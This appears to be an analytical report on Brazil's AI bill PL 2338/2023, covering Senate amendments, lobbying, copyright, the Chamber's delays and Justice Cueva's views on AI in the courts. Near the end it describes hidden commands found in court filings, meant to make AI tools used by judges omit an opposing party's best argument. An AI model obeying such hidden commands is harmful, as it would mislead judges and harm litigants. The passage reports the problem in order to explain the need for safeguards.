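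Rogério (2024), in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, also proposed that only specific legislation could regulate the circulation of online content, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it, where this might affect free expression. He relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires any restriction on expression to be set out in a law, so an agency's rules would not be enough. Gomes rejected the amendment in the version of 3 December, as Nucleo reported, but accepted it on 5 December as Article 77.

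The argument from the Covenant is a good one against letting a regulator write rules on content moderation. It is much weaker against the deleted entry, because Congress itself would have classified the systems by law. The entry also would not have given anyone the power to remove a post, though a regulator reviewing a platform's impact assessment might have put some pressure on the platform over what it promotes.

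Article 77 matters more than the deletion because it would prevent regulators from putting recommendation systems back on the open list. The commission's draft had allowed that and had also given users a right to an explanation, so the Senate's text sets lighter rules for these systems than the jurists proposed.

In the committee's debate on 5 December, Rogério asked who would decide which information had integrity, and warned of a "ministry of truth". Humberto Costa, of the governing Workers' Party, replied that the issue was who produces falsehoods, not who spreads them. He argued that someone who asks an AI system for an article, and pays for it, should get reliable information. This is a fairly good defence of Article 31, but it barely addresses recommendation. Viana closed the debate by saying that only people who manipulate false news fail to defend the integrity of information. Gomes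 had read out the deletions earlier in the same meeting.

The amendments show which senators asked for the change, but the evidence about companies is less direct. Unnamed sources involved in the talks told Nucleo that the technology giants and their allies had fought the restrictions, and some described Rogério as the companies' spokesman on the committee. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* also attributes the cuts to pressure from big technology companies and opposition politicians. The companies clearly had an interest in the result and seem likely to have influenced it. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, had said he would contest Rogério's two amendments in the plenary, but on 10 December the parties withdrew all their requests for separate votes, and the deletions stood.

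### Industry, digital rights groups and authors

Days before the committee voted, Brasil de Fato still listed the CNI, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. On 5 December Gomes thanked the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and the health confederation CNSaúde for their support, and said that the CNI had indicated "convergence" with the text. But Nucleo reported that he had rejected proposals from the CNI and the industry ministry. Both accounts could be right, since companies had by then won an optional preliminary assessment, an exemption for testing and fewer grounds for extending the high-risk list, but Gomes had refused to exempt all design and development of AI. He thought that covering every stage was part of the balance between rights and innovation. According to Tech Policy Press, the think tank ITS Rio still found the obligations in the November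 version broader than those in the EU's law.

Digital rights groups worried instead about discrimination. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (Azevedo et al., 2023) argued that AI reproduces the discrimination already present in society unless the law makes companies responsible for diversity and transparency from the design stage. Gomes argued similarly when he refused to drop the ban on live biometric identification, saying that the systems' mistakes fall mainly on marginalised groups. The coalition did not get a complete ban, but Gomes named it among the text's supporters. It presumably preferred a weakened bill to none.

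Authors gained the most from the Senate's changes. In April 2024, a group of music, audiovisual, publishing and press organisations sent senators a letter, published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), asking for clauses to stop AI from taking away the rights of artists, academics and journalists. The bill as filed had instead limited copyright with an exception for text and data mining. The Senate text requires developers to disclose which protected works they used and to pay for them, and it lets owners refuse the use of their works. Research institutions, museums, archives and libraries keep an exception for non-commercial purposes.

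Costa compared creative work to the iron that a metal industry needs, and argued that AI companies should have to pay for their raw material too. Randolfe Rodrigues read out a list of supporters that included Caetano Veloso, Gilberto Gil, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. Rogério agreed that authors deserved protection but thought the AI bill was the wrong place for it. He said Brazil already has a copyright law and two special laws on the same subject could conflict, so he suggested amending the copyright law urgently and in parallel. His point about drafting was reasonable, but a separate bill might have stalled while the AI bill went ahead. Gomes kept the clauses, with changes that he said balanced the interests of the sectors involved.

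Workers gained less. Costa described app workers who lose their accounts without knowing why, and called human review of such decisions elementary. Gomes accepted an amendment to encourage training programmes but rejected others that would have strengthened workers' protections. He considered the text a minimum guarantee, which the executive could develop into policy. Workers can probably still demand human review under the general rules, because systems for hiring and managing workers are high-risk, but the guidelines give them no further right that they could enforce in court.

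### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The Chamber set up a special committee on 20 May, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the Progressives (PP), became rapporteur. Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* counted at least 83 visits to the Chamber by big technology companies' lobbyists between 20 May and October 2025. It concluded that committee members had acted in the companies' favour after receiving lobbyists. The number of visits reflects the companies' effort but doesn't show how many people they persuaded, since lobbyists also visit people who already agree with them.

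The hearings reopened the question of who should coordinate the SIA. Slides from a hearing on 16 September 2025, which the Câmara dos Deputados published, called for the "sovereignty" of the sector agencies. They proposed that the SIA's members elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years, so the ANPD would no longer hold the role permanently. The slides also proposed reviewing the articles on impact assessments, certification and the public database of AI systems.

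By June 2026 Ribeiro had still not finished his report. At the start of the month he was in Lisbon, arguing for a "living law" on AI, a phrase Gomes had used two years before (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). On 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. He said that the Chamber was still working on the text and had to talk to the Senate before going further (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). There is a practical reason for those talks, since the Senate can reject the Chamber's amendments. Orlando Silva had hoped for an agreement between the two houses in April 2024, when it would have been easier to reach.

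Ribeiro ruled out adding incentives for data centres to the AI bill and asked Congress to give priority to a separate bill that contains them, as Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. In the Senate, Gomes had already rejected a proposal for duty-free zones for AI data centres, because cheap imports might hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

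In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. In the meantime, companies had no general AI law to follow but had to adapt to the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign. The argument over payment continued on 3 August, when Congress's advisory council on communication debated whether AI companies should pay journalists and other producers for the material their tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). Later that month, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described Ribeiro as continuing to discuss the digital economy during the campaign. On 1 October 2026, the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached to it.

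## What Cueva has said about regulating AI

The fullest record of Cueva's own views on AI regulation is in the transcripts of three Senate sessions he chaired in 2022: the commission's first meeting on 30 March, the vote on 1 December and the closing session on 6 December. He spoke fairly briefly at each, mostly about how far a law should go and how the commission had reached its text, and left the individual provisions to Mendes. In November 2026, he warned about AI's effect on the courts.

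### What he wanted at the start

On 30 March 2022 Cueva treated the question of whether Brazil should regulate AI as more or less settled. His reason, according to the Senado Federal transcript, was that Congress already had three bills before it. He singled out Bismarck's bill and said Brazil had got past the hesitation that still troubled professionals elsewhere. His argument concerns the commission's mandate more than AI. Pending bills show that legislators want a law, but not that a law would do more good than harm, a question Cueva did not discuss.

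He then listed five principles on which he saw relative consensus: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. These match the principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, whose work he had just mentioned. He added that studies had found basic agreement on core ethical principles that should underpin AI regulation, including privacy, non-discrimination and human control of technology. In both cases he was reporting what others agreed on, though he clearly thought it a sound place to start.

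The list of principles that Mendes read out in December began with the same words as Cueva's, but the commission had added others, including due process, the ability to contest decisions and full compensation for damage.

Cueva thought it would be harder to decide how far the law should consist of principles. He said it was risky to answer questions that nobody had yet asked. Some sectors were already using the technology, but it was still so new that nobody knew what the questions would be. Ana Frazão took this as a reason to listen before deciding. Mariana Valente similarly asked the commission to recognise where the technology was still too new and leave room for later intervention.

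Clara Iglesias Keller probably gave the best answer to Cueva's worry, though she did not present it as a reply. She agreed that AI was far from mature, but argued that policy made now would help determine what it became. She wanted Congress to use existing evidence, especially from Brazil, on how these systems behave. If she was right, developers will settle some of the open questions while lawmakers wait for them to become clear. Filipe Medon likewise wanted the law to contain concrete measures, for example to correct discrimination by algorithms.

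Cueva called the EU's work on **risk-based rules** relevant. He described its approach as defining in advance some activities risky enough to justify stricter regulation. His examples were subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and biometric identification in some circumstances. Both the EU's proposal and the commission's draft prohibited harmful uses of the first two, but Cueva spoke only of stricter regulation, so the speech is not evidence that he personally wanted bans.

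The speech also contains a tension that Cueva did not address. A list of risky uses is itself an answer given in advance, and he used the same Portuguese phrase, *de antemão* ("in advance"), both for what the EU was doing and for what he thought risky. The two ideas are compatible if the list covers only known dangers and can be extended later. The commission's draft works roughly like that, but Cueva did not propose it at the meeting.

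Cueva was more definite about procedure. He wanted the hearings to include a wide range of opposing views, which he considered fundamental to the legitimacy of the discussion. He also warned that some themes in the work plan might not reach the final text, because the commission could hardly cover all of them in four months.

### An "embryo" of regulation

Cueva opened the session of 6 December 2022 by saying that the three pending bills aimed to establish principles, rules, guidelines and foundations for regulating AI. According to the Senado Federal record, he then described the commission's own draft in the same terms, but replaced "foundations" with "an embryo of regulation". He did not explain the word, so it is weak evidence of his views, but he presumably saw the draft as a beginning that others would develop.

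That would fit his caution in March, but it fits the draft less well. The draft includes strict liability, a regulator and fines, so it is already quite developed, at least compared with PL 21/2020. The word also leaves open who should develop the rules further. Congress would need to pass a new law each time, whereas a regulator with power to extend the high-risk list could act without one.

Other members were similarly modest. Medon said on 1 December that the work was not finished, and Thiago Sombra called the draft a starting point that would need further discussion and changes in Congress.

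Cueva gave two slightly different accounts of whose opinions the text reflected. At the start of the session on 1 December, according to the Senado Federal transcript, he said it reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of the opinions gathered from the hearings, the international seminar and academic work. Near the end, he said it perhaps reflected an average opinion of the commission's members. The second account is easier to believe because the witnesses had disagreed about liability and about who should supervise AI, so there was no outside consensus on those subjects for the text to reflect.

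An average also depends on whose opinions go into it. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede made this point when it complained that the commission had no Black or Indigenous members. Some choices also have no midpoint. The commission could compromise on liability by setting different rules for different risk classes, but a given use of AI is either prohibited or not.

On 1 December Cueva said that the commission's members had feared doing too much or too little, and that they now seemed to have reached consensus on difficult matters. Five days later he said they all hoped they had not erred in either direction. The second statement is the better way to put it, because whether a rule is too strict or too lax depends on what companies, regulators and courts do with it, and agreement among 18 jurists cannot show that.

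He did not say what either mistake would look like. Critics soon gave examples of both. Pedro Ramos thought the bill was too close to the EU's model, while Azevedo and colleagues wanted more prohibitions. Each side could be right about different articles, so criticism from both does not prove that the commission struck the right balance.

Cueva hoped the work would help legislators in their own analysis. In neither session did he ask Congress to pass the draft unchanged.

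### The bill since 2022

Cueva has remained involved in the debate. A programme published by FGV Conhecimento (2023), part of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, lists him in the opening and first panel of an event on the legal framework for AI. He was also a scientific coordinator of a seminar on the same subject, according to Data Privacy Brasil. The programme published by the legal news site Migalhas lists him and Mendes as moderators of the keynote by Andrea Renda, a researcher on digital regulation at the think tank CEPS.

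His most substantial later contribution is *Inteligência Artificial Desafios Regulatórios* (2026), a 37-chapter book he edited with Bruno Bioni, Fabrício da Mota Alves and Mendes. He, Mendes and Beatriz Kira wrote a chapter on the foundations and structure of PL 2338/2023. That chapter is the natural place to look for his considered account of the bill, although it was written jointly, as the draft bill was.

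Other contributors wrote the chapters on the most disputed subjects. Medon and Anderson Schreiber covered liability, Victor Marcel Pinheiro and Alves covered enforcement, and Vitor Ido and Helena Ferraro covered copyright. Marcelo Crespo asked how to regulate AI without sabotaging the future. Editing the collection does not commit Cueva to any of their conclusions, or to the views in the preface, where Pacheco praises the Senate text as balanced and genuinely Brazilian but expects the book's scrutiny of it to help the Chamber produce a better one.

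In the three Senate sessions, Cueva took no position on whether liability should be strict, which body should regulate AI or how the law should treat copyright. His fifth principle, *responsabilidade*, can mean liability as well as accountability in Portuguese, but as a general principle it does not specify who has to prove fault. On innovation, he only listed inclusive growth among the principles. No statement by him on the Senate's amendments or the delay in the Chamber has been found.

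Some of Cueva's colleagues have been more outspoken, in an article he did not sign. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) recalled that Sam Altman and other technology leaders had asked the US Congress two years earlier for extensive, preventive regulation. They wrote that Congress was now hearing a very different message, and partly blamed the industry's realignment with the Trump administration.

### AI in the courts

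Mendes included the administration of justice when she read out the high-risk list on 1 December 2022. Cueva called her report careful and put it to the vote without discussing that entry. He didn't comment on the right to human review either. His closest remark was in March, when he included human control of technology in the ethical core, but that idea is too general to establish how closely a judge must check a machine's work.

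He has since had some part in the STJ's own decisions about technology, as a member of its commission on information technology, AI and cybersecurity. The STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2025) lists him at a meeting on 3 December 2025. Earlier that year he was due to speak on the use of AI by courts and judges at a Brazil–China event, according to a programme published by ANPR, the federal prosecutors' association. A programme from TRF2 (2025), a federal appeals court, lists him at another event on AI in the judiciary.

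The STJ's judges can use a system called Logos to produce case reports and draft decisions. *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (Bonin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the court was preparing to train them to use it. A case report sets out the history of a case and each side's arguments, so an error there may mislead the judge about the facts. A draft decision also proposes an outcome and reasons for it. The judge who signs the decision is responsible for it, but one who is short of time may accept a plausible draft without asking whether another outcome would be better.

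Logos would probably be high-risk under both the commission's draft and the Senate text, since drafting decisions seems to go well beyond administrative support. The STJ would then have to test the system and assess its impact, among other duties. Cueva did not discuss tools of this kind in his Senate statements, so they don't show whether he thinks those duties suit his court.

In the same month, the STJ found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, as Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. The discovery shows why such checks matter. A hidden command is text that a human reader is unlikely to notice but that an AI system may treat as an instruction, for example to leave out the other side's best argument. Luis Felipe Salomão, another STJ judge, said the systems the court uses day to day have barriers against this kind of fraud. The count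 covers only the filings the court found, so it cannot show how often the barriers fail. A judge who reads the machine's report but not the filing itself would have little chance of noticing a command that got past them.

On 23 November 2026 Cueva told the news site bahia.ba that AI could overload the Brazilian courts. Cedar News' *Ministro do STJ alerta que IA pode sobrecarregar a Justiça no Brasil* (2026) reported the warning but not his reasons. AI could make petitions and appeals so easy to write that people file many more of them, or judges and their staff might have to spend more time checking filings for invented precedents. It is unclear whether Cueva had either of these in mind.

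On the same day, Ricardo Lewandowski, a former justice minister, spoke to reporters at the national bar conference in Salvador. He said that AI could speed up the courts but could also make judging mechanical, according to Bahia Notícias' *Lewandowski alerta para riscos da inteligência artificial na advocacia e no Judiciário*. He was not answering Cueva, and both predictions could be right, because a court could decide each case faster and still fall behind if lawyers used AI to file more cases. The backlog would then put judges under pressure to rely more heavily on tools like Logos.

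The bill would do little to prevent that kind of overload. The justice entry in its list of high-risk uses is aimed at systems that help judges, so it probably would not cover a lawyer's drafting tool.
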